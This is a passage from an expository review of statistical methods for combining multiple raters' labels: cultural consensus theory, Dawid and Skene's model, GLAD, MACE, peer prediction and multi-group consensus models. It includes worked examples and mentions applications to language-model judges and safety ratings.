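With the competences in hand, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of each answer, much as in Dawid and Skene's E-step. One difference is that Romney and colleagues treat all L options as equally likely beforehand, where Dawid and Skene estimate how common each category is. For true-false questions, the calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which each informant's weight is

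ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)],

the logarithm of the odds that the informant is right. The three informants above get weights of 2.20, 1.73 and 1.39. If the first says "true" and the other two say "false", their combined weight is larger, and the probability of "false" is 0.72.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students a true-false test of 40 general-knowledge questions, then estimated each student's competence using only the matches between students' answers. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the competences calculated from the students' scores but were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 against 0.49. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, a ratio of just over five. In two multiple-choice university exams, the same comparison gave correlations of 0.98 for 60 students and 0.89 for 35.

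The recovered key agreed with the researchers' key on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Most of the students answered "true", but Kirk Douglas played the role. The posterior probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that Romney and colleagues called them uninteresting, so they did not distinguish this answer from the other 39. Romney and colleagues concede that nobody can guard against such errors completely.

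Two of the other 39 answers are also doubtful. The researchers' answer key counts it as true that Nero fiddled while Rome burned, but the story is a legend, and the fiddle did not yet exist. The key also counts it as false that Vesuvius destroyed Herculaneum in AD 79, although the eruption destroyed both Herculaneum and Pompeii. The students' consensus matched the key on both questions. These matches are evidence only that the students and researchers had learned the same thing.

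Romney and colleagues then repeated the analysis with just four students, two strong and two weak, and recovered 37 of the 40 answers. They call this remarkable, but their table of response patterns shows that a majority vote would have recovered 30 of those answers. The students split two against two on the other ten questions, where a majority vote could only guess, and the model got seven of them right. Its key matches the answers of the highest-rated student on 39 of the 40 questions, and its main achievement was to find that student without using the correct answers. The posterior probabilities were again too high, since one of the three wrong answers had a probability of 0.98.

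### Diseases in Guatemala

Weller had earlier asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases in two ways. Twenty-four people divided them into contagious and not contagious, and 23 divided them by whether they need "hot" or "cold" medicine. The hot-cold distinction comes from the ancient theory of bodily humours, and many writers had described it as a shared belief in Latin America.

For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and the model assigned every disease to one group or the other with a probability above 0.9999. For hot and cold, the first two factors were almost equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues then analyzed the other 12 informants separately, in case they formed a subgroup with its own beliefs, but again found no dominant factor. They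 concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine. A majority vote would have produced an answer key for both tasks without revealing this lack of consensus on hot and cold.

The near-certainty about each disease is harder to accept. Fourteen people called tonsillitis contagious and ten did not. An informant of average competence should be right 91% of the time, so each vote multiplies the odds by about ten, and a margin of four votes gives odds of about 10,000 to 1 that tonsillitis is contagious. But if 24 such people were answering independently, they would split this evenly on only about one question in 50,000. Tonsillitis must have been a harder question than measles, which everyone called contagious. The model cannot represent this difference because it assumes that all questions are equally hard.

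### How many informants are enough

The consensus model's appeal for fieldworkers was that it justified small samples. *Culture as Consensus* includes a table of the smallest number of informants needed, and a cleaner version appears two years later in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988). These are the figures for reaching the required confidence on at least 95% of true-false questions:

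| Required confidence | D = 0.5 | D = 0.6 | D = 0.7 | D = 0.8 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

To see where the 9 comes from, take informants with a competence of 0.7, who are right 85% of the time. Each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. A confidence of 0.99 requires odds of 99 to 1, so an answer must lead by at least three votes (5.7³ is about 180). With nine informants, the right answer leads by that much on 97% of questions, but with seven or eight it does on fewer than 95%.

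Batchelder and Romney point out that these numbers are somewhat too low, because they treat the competences as known when in practice the researcher has to estimate them. A larger problem is that the numbers assume local independence. By this table, nine judges should be plenty, but the nine language model judges in Kohli's study were wrong on about 9% of their unanimous verdicts.

### The informal version for rating scales

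The match-rate formulas apply only to questions with exactly one correct option, so they don't suit a scale from 1 to 5, where an answer can be nearly right. For ratings and rankings, researchers use an informal version of the model. They compute the correlation between each pair of informants across all the questions and run a factor analysis on those correlations. Spearman's argument again justifies the method. If informants' errors are independent, the correlation between two informants is the product of each one's correlation with the answer key, so the equations have the same form as before. The estimated answers are averages of the ratings, with more weight given to people who agree more with the group.

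Weller's later guide, *Cultural consensus theory* (2007), describes the informal version as a set of procedures that obtains similar information with fewer assumptions. The informal version has no guessing rule, however, so a loading of 0.7 no longer means that someone knows 70% of the answers. Gatewood and Cameron, who used this version for their tourism survey, describe the first loading as a measure of how well a person represents the whole sample's answers.

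Correlations ignore differences in average score and in spread. A lenient judge who always gives one point more than a strict judge has a correlation of 1 with that judge, so the two get the same loading. But correlations are unreliable for a rater whose scores hardly vary, so psychiatrist C would probably get a low loading. A similar problem arises if everyone gives almost every item a high score, because the correlations then depend on small and noisy differences. Gatewood and Cameron recommend choosing questions so that about half have an average answer below the midpoint of the scale. For this reason, they wrote most of their 119 questions as pairs of opposites. This is easier with survey statements than with a collection of chatbot replies.

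### The 1988 model and Dawid and Skene's

*Test Theory Without an Answer Key* treats yes-no questions more generally. Batchelder and Romney give each informant a hit rate (sensitivity) and a false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). These two rates determine a two-category confusion matrix, so this is Dawid and Skene's model for yes-no labels. Neither the 1986 paper nor the 1988 one cites Dawid and Skene. Batchelder and Romney did recognize that they had a latent class model with people and questions exchanged. Latent class analysis normally uses people's answers to sort the people into types, but here the answers are used to sort the questions. The program they used for maximum likelihood estimation tabulated every possible combination of answers and could handle only about six informants. The EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene had published nine years earlier does not have this limit.

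The consensus model follows if knowledge and guessing produce the two rates:

hit rate = D + (1 − D)g

false-alarm rate = (1 − D)g

Here g is the probability of saying "yes" when guessing, and competence, D, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The strict rater in the last section, who flags 95% of unsafe replies and half of the safe ones, has a competence of 0.45 and says "unsafe" 91% of the time when guessing. For yes-no questions, D and g carry the same information as a confusion matrix, as long as the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate. The 1986 model loses some of that information because it fixes g at one half. It therefore treats the strict rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels as equally trustworthy, although the "safe" labels are far better evidence.

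Batchelder and Romney tested this restriction by dividing 40 of the 41 students into ten groups of four. The general model fitted well overall. Fixing g at one half made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.013), most clearly in two of the ten groups. The restriction had less effect on the estimates of competence. The estimates from the match rates correlated at 0.91 with maximum likelihood estimates that made the same assumption about guessing. They also simulated ten informants answering 50 questions, and the average estimates came within 0.02 of the true competences. Because they generated the answers from the model itself, the simulations support the estimation method but do not test the model's assumptions.

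The two approaches differ more when there are more than two options. In the consensus model, each correct answer has probability D + (1 − D)/L and each wrong one has probability (1 − D)/L. With four options and a competence of 0.7, each row of the confusion matrix has 0.775 on the diagonal and 0.075 everywhere else. The consensus model therefore needs one parameter per informant, while Dawid and Skene's needs 12. For the five anaesthetists, that would be five parameters instead of 60.

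The model has so few parameters that it can be used to analyse four students and 40 questions. But it treats every error as a random guess, which doesn't explain why the anaesthetists' errors were usually of one point. A confusion matrix can correct the errors of the rater in the last section who always scores one point too high. In this model, that rater never matches a perfect rater, so their corrected match rate on a four-point scale is −1/3, which is worse than guessing.

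Batchelder and Romney also proposed letting questions differ in difficulty by multiplying an informant's odds of knowing the answer by an "easiness" value for the question. Later consensus models include both question difficulty and individual guessing bias. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014) describe one such model in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*.

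### Aunger's objection and the replies

Aunger, an anthropologist at Cambridge, objected in 1999 to the idea that a culture consists of what its members agree on. Every belief starts with one person, and he asked how common it must become to count as cultural. Where people disagree widely, only a few may hold the most common answers, and there may be nobody who holds every answer in the key. He proposed that culture is what people learn from one another, whether or not it is widespread, and that anthropologists should study how beliefs spread and vary within a group.

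If culture is what people learn from one another, agreement is a poor way to detect it. Hot-cold beliefs about food and illness spread from person to person over centuries, yet studies keep finding too little agreement about them to pass the consensus test. Conversely, Boster and Weller found that Americans, who had no hot-cold system, agreed about which foods are "hot" or "cold" as much as people who had an explicit one. The Americans seem to have answered from what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature. Aunger argues that a researcher who didn't already know American culture would have concluded that they had a theory of humours.

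Aunger also tested the method on food taboos, using interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He repeated the analysis on many subsamples of the data, for instance leaving out the youngest people, using other sets of questions or coding the answers differently. The supposedly shared beliefs changed from one analysis to the next. Random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group gave answer keys that differed almost as much as those of separate ethnic groups. People's competence scores depended on whom he grouped them with, and the high scorers were not more intelligent or better educated than others, nor were they the recognized keepers of tradition.

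Aunger acknowledges that some of these procedures, such as how he built samples and recoded data, break the unwritten rules of consensus analysis. The instability they produce is therefore less damaging to the model. But the result for random samples from one ethnic group doesn't depend on an unusual choice of people, and it is hard to reconcile with the confidence levels in the table of how many informants are needed.

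The counterexamples about hot and cold foods are less of a problem for the model because the two sides mean different things by "culture". Romney and colleagues study shared knowledge, so for them the disagreement in Guatemala was a discovery about a belief that others had assumed was shared. The analysis also correctly detected that the Americans shared something. A high eigenvalue ratio is evidence that people answer alike, but they may do so because they learned the same rule, reasoned in the same way from common experience, or made the same mistake.

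Defenders of the model also make a modest claim for its answers. The 2007 guide says that the model estimates the "culturally appropriate or correct" answers. Gatewood and Cameron put "correct" in quotation marks and define it as the answer most representative of the group. In Weller's Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 informants said that polio is not contagious. This may well be an accurate account of what people in that town believed, but it is medically wrong, and more interviews in the town would not have revealed the error. The successful tests with students don't show that the model's answers are factually true, because they used questions for which the popular answer and the researchers' answer nearly always coincided.

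On this reading, "competence" is a misleading name. In the tourism survey, people aged 60 or older had an average loading of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for those in their thirties. Households earning less than $25,000 averaged 0.44, and those earning $75,000 to $99,000 averaged 0.61. The views of older and poorer islanders were less typical of the sample, but it would be odd to conclude that they know less about what tourism does to their islands. Using typicality as a measure of knowledge in a weighted average gives their views less weight.

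Aunger asked which group to analyse, and the model's factor analysis still provides no way to decide. He grants that it is sensible for a person's score to depend on the comparison group. Gatewood and Cameron could look for an island effect because they had recorded where people lived and suspected that it mattered. A developer who applies the model to the DICES safety ratings must also choose which raters to analyse together, since Millennials and older raters may not share an answer key.

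## Tests and extensions with human annotators, 2009 to 2018

Epidemiologists used Dawid and Skene's model long before most computer scientists needed it. The need arose with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Zheng, Li and colleagues reported in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* that more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries had done tasks there by 2017. Researchers could now buy thousands of labels quickly and cheaply, but they didn't know the workers, some of whom answered at random to get paid faster. To guard against this, researchers usually bought several labels for each item and combined them.

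Many of today's baselines come from this period. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, a guide to a labelling tool, lists majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, and GLAD (2009) as the methods the tool should improve on.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the original model on a large set of cheap labels. College students had already marked the dictionary senses of common words in a collection of sentences, usually with one student per sentence, at a cost of about $0.70 per sentence. For 45 of these words, Passonneau and Carpenter paid 228 Mechanical Turk workers to label about 1,000 sentences per word. Each sentence received up to 25 labels, which together cost $0.33. The students had agreed poorly on many of the words, but for 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a sense with a probability above 0.99 to about 80% or more of the sentences.

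These probabilities are probably too high, because the model treats the workers' errors as independent. Passonneau and Carpenter had no answer key for the senses, and the students' labels matched the workers' most common answer more often than the model's. They still prefer the model's labels, because they estimate that a student's label carries no more information than a worker's, and the model combines many workers.

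It is hard to say whether the student or the workers were right about the verb "meet". In 19% of the sentences containing it, the student chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" and the largest group of workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's next version dropped the sense those workers chose. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that no individual can settle such cases, because the right answer comes from consensus among speakers of the language. This is close to the anthropologists' idea of a culturally correct answer. On this view, a crowd's agreement is good evidence of the right answer, provided that the crowd resembles those speakers.

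### Hard items and careless raters

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally reliable on easy and hard items of the same category. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, replaced this assumption with a model called GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". It handles questions with two possible answers:

P(rater i is right about item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

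Here αᵢ is the rater's ability and βⱼ is the item's easiness, which is always positive. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time if the easiness is 0.25. A rater with an ability of zero is guessing. A rater with a negative ability is usually wrong, so the model counts that rater's labels in reverse. The EM algorithm estimates the abilities and easiness values along with the answers.

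An item's easiness multiplies the weight of every vote on that item by the same number, so if the two answers are equally common overall and we know the raters' abilities, easiness can't change which answer is more probable. Accounting for easiness does make the model less confident about hard items, which Dawid and Skene's model can't do. It also improves the estimates of ability, because an error on a hard item counts less against a rater.

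Whitehill and colleagues showed the second benefit in a simulation. Fifty raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All raters labelled the easy images correctly, while on the hard ones good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but with that many good raters a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reported errors make sense if the ratio was reversed, with about two good raters and 48 bad ones.

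GLAD has the advantage in that case because Dawid and Skene's model weights raters by their accuracy over all the images. Good raters are right 97.5% of the time and bad raters 77%, so the model gives a good rater about three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images, where the votes matter, a good rater should have about 18 times the weight.

The gain was smaller with real people. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine or posed, a difference that shows in the muscles around the eyes. They then compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. GLAD agreed with the experts on 125 photographs, majority vote agreed on 115, and calling every smile posed would have agreed on 102.

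GLAD also cannot represent an item that misleads competent people. If a rater's ability is positive, the probability of a right answer never falls below one half, however hard the item is. GLAD would model the general-knowledge question about Spartacus, which most of Romney's students got wrong, as an ordinary question with the opposite answer.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, concentrated on careless raters instead. In their model, a rater either copies the right answer, with probability θ, or "spams", which means choosing a label by habit without regard to the item. One spammer may always pick the first option and another may pick at random. If ξ(l) is how often a spamming rater picks label l, then

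P(rater reports l) = (1 − θ)ξ(l), plus θ if l is the right answer.

This is the know-or-guess rule of cultural consensus theory, with a separate guessing habit for each rater. For yes-no questions, θ and ξ are the D and g of Batchelder and Romney's 1988 model, which Hovy and colleagues do not cite. With four possible labels, MACE estimates four numbers per rater instead of the 12 in a full confusion matrix, but it cannot correct a careful rater's systematic mistakes.

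Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels with known answers. In the better of two versions, the estimates of θ had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with the raters' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average agreement with the others. On one dataset, 93% of MACE's answers were right, and leaving out the least certain quarter of its answers raised this to 98%.

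Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, went further and removed spammers altogether. They define a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the true answer, and score each rater by

(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

For yes-no labels, this score is the square of competence in the 1988 consensus model. A spammer scores 0, while a perfect rater and one who is always wrong both score 1. The algorithm starts with a prior that pulls every rater's score towards 0, and estimates from the data how strong the pull should be for each rater. It drops the raters with the strongest pull, re-estimates the answers and repeats.

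Dawid and Skene's model gives no weight to a spammer's labels if it has estimated the spammer's confusion matrix exactly, but with few labels the estimates are noisy. Identifying spammers also lets a project stop paying them. According to Raykar and Yu, their method is at least as accurate as earlier ones and uses far fewer raters. However, it might drop psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every reply the same score on principle.

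### Using the items and the other raters

The models above use only the labels an item receives. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, also use the item's content. They were developing software to find cancer in medical images, and had to train it mostly on radiologists' opinions because the definitive test, a biopsy, is invasive and expensive.

Their model replaces Dawid and Skene's single prevalence with a classifier that uses measurements of a suspicious region to estimate the probability that it is cancerous. The E-step combines this estimate with the radiologists' labels. The M-step uses the resulting probabilities to retrain the classifier and re-estimate each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity. On a log-odds scale, the classifier's estimate is added to the weighted sum of the radiologists' votes, like the vote of an extra rater who has seen every item.

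Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results, using labels from five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous region scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.991 for the model's labels and 0.962 for the majority's. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the difference almost disappeared (0.944 against 0.937). One likely reason is that the simulated radiologists made independent errors by design. The classifier still benefited from joint training, with an area under the curve of 0.879, compared with 0.828 for one trained on majority votes and 0.909 for one trained on biopsy results.

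A classifier added as an extra rater is not independent of the raters it learns from. If all the radiologists misread the same visible feature, the classifier will learn the mistake and then appear to confirm it. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) left models with such a classifier out of its comparison, partly because a badly chosen model of the items biases the other estimates.

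Other raters can also provide information about a rater with few labels. Someone who got two of four items right may be a poor rater or an unlucky one. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which Bob Carpenter described in an unpublished 2008 manuscript, assume that the raters' error rates come from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution from everyone's labels. Suppose the crowd as a whole suggests a starting estimate for each rater that is worth ten labels, eight of them right. Two right out of four then becomes 10 out of 14, or 71%. Fifty right out of 100 becomes 58 out of 110, or 53%, because so many labels outweigh the starting estimate. (The example pretends that we know which labels are right. The model has to estimate this too.)

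### How the models compared with majority vote

Paun and colleagues ran six models and majority vote on four datasets with reference answers. Three of the datasets came from Mechanical Turk, with ten labels per item. The workers chose word senses, judged which of two events came first, or decided whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment). The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark whether a phrase introduces something new, refers back to something, states a property or refers to nothing. These are the shares of correct answers for majority vote and three of the models:

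| Dataset | Items | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Hierarchical Dawid and Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 177 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Order of events | 462 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Modelling the raters brought no clear improvement on the first two datasets. In the word-sense task, nearly everyone was right, so there were hardly any errors to correct. On textual entailment, the gain was two or three points, but Dawid and Skene's lead over majority vote was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

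On Phrase Detectives, by contrast, Dawid and Skene's model halved majority vote's error rate, which amounts to about 350 more correct answers. A few skilled players supplied most of the labels, and many weaker players supplied the rest. Some players who admitted to spamming marked almost everything as "new", the most common category, so a spammer could be right more than half the time. This is probably why majority vote did badly on the rarer categories. It found an average of 63% of the items in each of the four categories, while Dawid and Skene's model found 87%.

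The hierarchical model did much worse than Dawid and Skene's on this dataset, although it usually did best on the others. Paun and colleagues suggest this is because the players formed a skilled group and an unskilled group, while the model assumes a single population with a typical member. A version that allows for two groups might do better.

Most of the improvement seems to come from modelling differences between raters. A model that gave every rater the same confusion matrix did slightly worse than majority vote on both textual entailment and Phrase Detectives, as did a model of item difficulty alone on textual entailment. A model with both difficulty and rater differences scored 0.93 on textual entailment, no better than the hierarchical model without difficulty. GLAD was not among the six models compared, but this result gives little reason to expect much from modelling difficulty on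 such data.

Paun and colleagues also used a small sample of the correct answers, for example five per category, to match the models' estimated categories to the actual ones.

In another test, which needs no answer key, they hid some labels and checked how well each model predicted them. Dawid and Skene's model did worst on word senses, where half the raters had labelled only about 20 items, too few to estimate a whole confusion matrix. The hierarchical models did better because they shared information between raters. However, a model could predict the labels perfectly without finding the right answers, because it has learned which mistakes the raters share.

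Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets in 2017 and found that none was consistently best. They concluded that the aggregation problem was not fully solved. They also warned that screening workers with questions whose answers are known may not improve the results.

One of their own examples shows how fragile these methods can be with little data. Three workers judge whether pairs of product listings describe the same product:

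| Worker | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | – | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

Worker 3 is right about every pair, but majority vote gets pair 6 wrong and has a tie on pair 1. Zheng and colleagues apply a method called PM, which starts from the majority answers and then gives each worker a weight of

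−log(worker's mistakes / most mistakes by any worker).

They break the tie in favour of "yes". The workers then have three, two and one apparent mistakes, so worker 3 gets the largest weight. After further rounds, the method finds all six answers. If they had broken the tie the other way, each worker would have had two mistakes and a weight of zero, and the method would have had no basis for choosing any answer.

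### When most raters are wrong

All of these methods can work when only a minority of raters are competent, if the others are guessing. Raykar and colleagues simulated one expert and seven novices, and the area under the curve was 0.967 for their model's labels and 0.872 for majority vote. Hovy and colleagues simulated 20 raters, of whom at most half were good and the rest labelled at random or always chose the first option. MACE needed fewer good raters than majority vote to reach high accuracy, though raters who always chose the first option were harder to deal with than random ones.

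Aggregation is a much harder problem when the majority shares a wrong belief, which can also happen with language model judges. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that is the state's largest city. People who make this mistake agree with one another, so an aggregation model may estimate that they are the most accurate.

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, deal with this by also asking each person to predict how many others will give each answer. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that most people will say Philadelphia. A simple rule is then to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

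For example, suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, 80% of people see evidence that makes them say "true", but if it is false, 70% still do. Someone who says "true" should give the statement a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53 of being true, and so expect about 75% of people to say "true". Someone who says "false" should expect 74%. If the statement is false, only 70% say "true", which is less than either group expected. The correct answer, "false", is therefore surprisingly popular. We could not have learned this from the votes alone, because we would also need to know how many people would have said "true" if the statement had been true.

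McCoy and Prelec built this idea into a probabilistic model that allows for noisy answers and can estimate each person's expertise. They compared it with majority vote and a Bayesian version of the cultural consensus model in seven studies, with 220 people and 490 items on state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and trivia. When they treated each item separately, their model made 27% fewer errors than majority vote. When they removed people's predictions about others, its results were almost identical to those of majority vote, so the gain came from those predictions.

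The consensus model also did well, using only people's votes. It was about as accurate as the peer-prediction model in most of the studies, but less accurate in one of the three on state capitals. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.74 with people's actual performance, compared with 0.79 for the peer-prediction model's estimates of expertise. By McCoy and Prelec's own figures, only four of their eight datasets met the usual standard of an eigenvalue ratio of at least 3, although they write that most did. The consensus model also performed well on some of the other four.

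Part of the consensus model's success depended on the wording of the questions. Every question about capitals asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, so people who didn't know tended to say "true". The model has a guessing bias for each person, which could account for this tendency. McCoy and Prelec then reversed the coding of half the questions in each study, so that "true" became "false" in both the votes and the correct answers. In two of the studies of capitals and both studies of art prices, the consensus model's agreement with the correct answers fell to about chance. The recoding hardly affected the peer-prediction model.

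The original 1986 model would not have this problem, because reversing a question for everyone leaves every match rate the same. But it has no guessing bias parameter, so it can't discount people who say "true" when they don't know. Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices also require each category to mean the same thing across items. If raters choose the better of two answers shown in random order, "the first one" means something different for each pair. A confusion matrix can then capture a habit of choosing the first answer, but not a shared preference for a trait such as length.

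Peer prediction requires an extra question per item, and it fails if people have no idea what others think. It also assumes that one answer is correct and that people differ only in what they know. If two groups of raters have different standards for what counts as a harmful reply, and each knows how common the other's standard is, both will predict the votes accurately, so neither answer will be surprisingly popular.

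## Consensus models with more than one answer key

When two groups of raters apply different standards, a model with a single answer key treats one standard as error. Suppose ten people in two groups answer a long list of true-false questions. People in the same group agree on every question, while people from different groups agree on half, as they would by chance. The corrected match rate is therefore 1 within a group and 0 across groups, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the match table are the group sizes.

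A 6–4 split gives eigenvalues of 6 and 4. Their ratio is 1.5, well below the usual cutoff of 3, so the researcher knows something is wrong. An 8–2 split gives a ratio of 4, which passes. The eight then get a competence of 1 and the two dissenters get 0, so the dissenters' votes have no weight, even though they agree with each other on every question. Romney and colleagues also wanted every loading to be positive, so two loadings near zero might make a careful researcher suspicious, but two people who guessed every answer would also have loadings near zero.

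A larger minority can also go unnoticed if the two keys overlap:

| Split | Matches across groups | Eigenvalues | Ratio | Competence, larger group | Competence, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 50% | 6 and 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 50% | 8 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 75% | 7.6 and 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 6–4 | 0% | 10 and 0 | unlimited | 1 | −1 |

In the third row, the four dissenters look like slightly less knowledgeable members of one culture, and the six outvote them on every question that divides the groups. In the last row, the groups give opposite answers to every question. The ratio is as high as it can be, and the second group is visible only in the negative loadings.

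### A separate key for each group

One remedy is to split the sample and analyse each part separately, as Gatewood and Cameron did with the islanders, but this requires knowing in advance which characteristic divides people. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) describes a model, published by Royce Anders and William Batchelder in 2012, that finds the groups from the answers alone. The model handles yes-no questions and assigns each respondent to one of several groups, each with its own answer key.

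Leaving out differences in difficulty, the rule for a respondent in group v is

P(respondent i says "yes" to question k) = Dᵢ Z(v, k) + (1 − Dᵢ)gᵢ

where Z(v, k) is 1 if the group's answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Competence, D, and the guessing bias, g, mean the same as before, except that competence is now knowledge of one's own group's answers. Nobody knows which group a respondent belongs to, so the model adds up the possibilities:

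P(all answers of respondent i) = Σᵥ π(v) × Πₖ P(answer to question k, given group v's key)

Here π(v) is the share of respondents in group v. Dawid and Skene's likelihood has the same form, but with categories of items in place of groups of people. This model has to sort people into groups and items into categories at the same time, because the answer keys are also unknown.

Only questions on which the keys differ give information about membership. If a respondent has a competence of 0.7 and says "yes" half the time when guessing, each answer to such a question multiplies the odds of one group over the other by 5.7, the same factor as for a vote in the earlier sample-size calculation. If the groups are equally large and this person sides with group A on four of five such questions, the odds are about 180 to 1 in favour of A. With two of three, they are less than 6 to 1. Both figures overstate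 the certainty, because the calculation takes the keys and the person's competence as known.

### Scores, scale use and difficulty

The 2014 model extends the idea to scores on a continuous scale. It first converts each score x between 0 and 1 to ln(x / (1 − x)), which can be any number, positive or negative. It then assumes that a respondent privately forms an appraisal of the item and reports a distorted version of it:

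appraisal = T(v, k) + error

report = aᵢ × appraisal + bᵢ

T(v, k) is group v's answer for item k. The typical size of the error is Eᵢ × λ(v, k), where Eᵢ is smaller for more competent respondents and λ is larger for items the group finds harder. The scale bias, a, spreads a respondent's scores out or squeezes them together, and the shift bias, b, moves them all up or down.

Anders and colleagues illustrate scale and shift bias with a person judging how dangerous it is to eat three kinds of fish after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The consensus values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The person has a scale bias of 0.75 and a shift bias of 1.5, so without any error in the appraisals, the reported scores would be 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93. The person considers all the fish fairly dangerous but ranks them correctly. The model can correct for these biases, so a strict judge and a lenient one can share an answer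 key.

The model infers difficulty from how widely a group's answers vary. In one of the paper's studies, 18 students estimated the probability of 30 future events. Their appraisals varied about twice as much on whether the United States would recognize same-sex marriage by the end of Barack Obama's presidency as on whether it would tighten gun laws. The model treats the marriage question as harder, though it may simply have been more divisive.

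Many ratings of AI outputs use a few ordered options, such as 1 to 5. Anders and Batchelder's ordinal model (2013) places cut points along the line of appraisals, so a respondent picks 3 when their appraisal falls between the second and third cut points. The biases a and b stretch and shift the cut points. *The interval truth model* (Kloft, 2024) estimates a group's answer as a range of values rather than a single point, which suits questions about risk or the meaning of words such as "probably".

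All these bias corrections are relative to the rest of the group. In the continuous model, Anders and colleagues fix the average shift bias in each group at zero, because otherwise the model could raise everyone's bias and lower every answer in the key without changing its predictions. So if everyone in a group scores leniently, that leniency becomes part of the group's key. The model cannot distinguish a group that uses the scale generously from one that has lower standards.

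### Choosing the number of groups

The researcher has to tell the 2014 model how many groups to look for. Anders and colleagues prove a result that helps with this choice. Under the model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three correlations:

- the first person's answers with the key of their own group
- the second person's answers with the key of their own group
- the two keys with each other

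If everyone shares a key, the last correlation is 1 and Spearman's argument applies, so the table of correlations has one large eigenvalue. With several keys, the table usually has as many large eigenvalues as there are groups.

The researcher plots the eigenvalues, fits the model with a few plausible numbers of groups, and generates 500 artificial datasets from each fitted version. The researcher then chooses the smallest number of groups whose artificial data reproduce the eigenvalues of the real data. Anders and colleagues have the researcher judge this match by eye. A second check measures how much the spread of answers varies across items, which shows whether the model needs difficulty values.

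The procedure worked on simulated data with three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions. Models with one or two groups failed the eigenvalue check. The three-group model passed and put all 60 people in the right group, and the four-group model left its fourth group empty. Anders and colleagues also report recovering groups of only six people from 30 questions, but they warn in a footnote that a group may not produce a visible eigenvalue if it is much smaller than the largest group or if its key is highly correlated with another group's key. The ratio fails in the same two cases, which are the second and third rows of the table above.

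Real data are less clear. In an online survey, 66 people rated how important 30 habits are for good health. A model with one key failed the eigenvalue check. A model with two keys and no difficulty values failed the second check, and adding difficulty values fixed that but left the second eigenvalue too small. Anders and colleagues therefore chose three keys, for groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The correlations between the keys ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. On a standard measure of fit that penalizes complexity, three keys scored only slightly better than two (8,996 versus 9,001, where lower is better).

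The largest group rated most habits as less important than the other two groups did, which could reflect a difference in how they used the scale. Of the two small groups, one regards animal products as good for health and the other is more against them. That difference is harder to explain by scale use, because shifting or stretching a scale can't reverse the order in which someone ranks two items.

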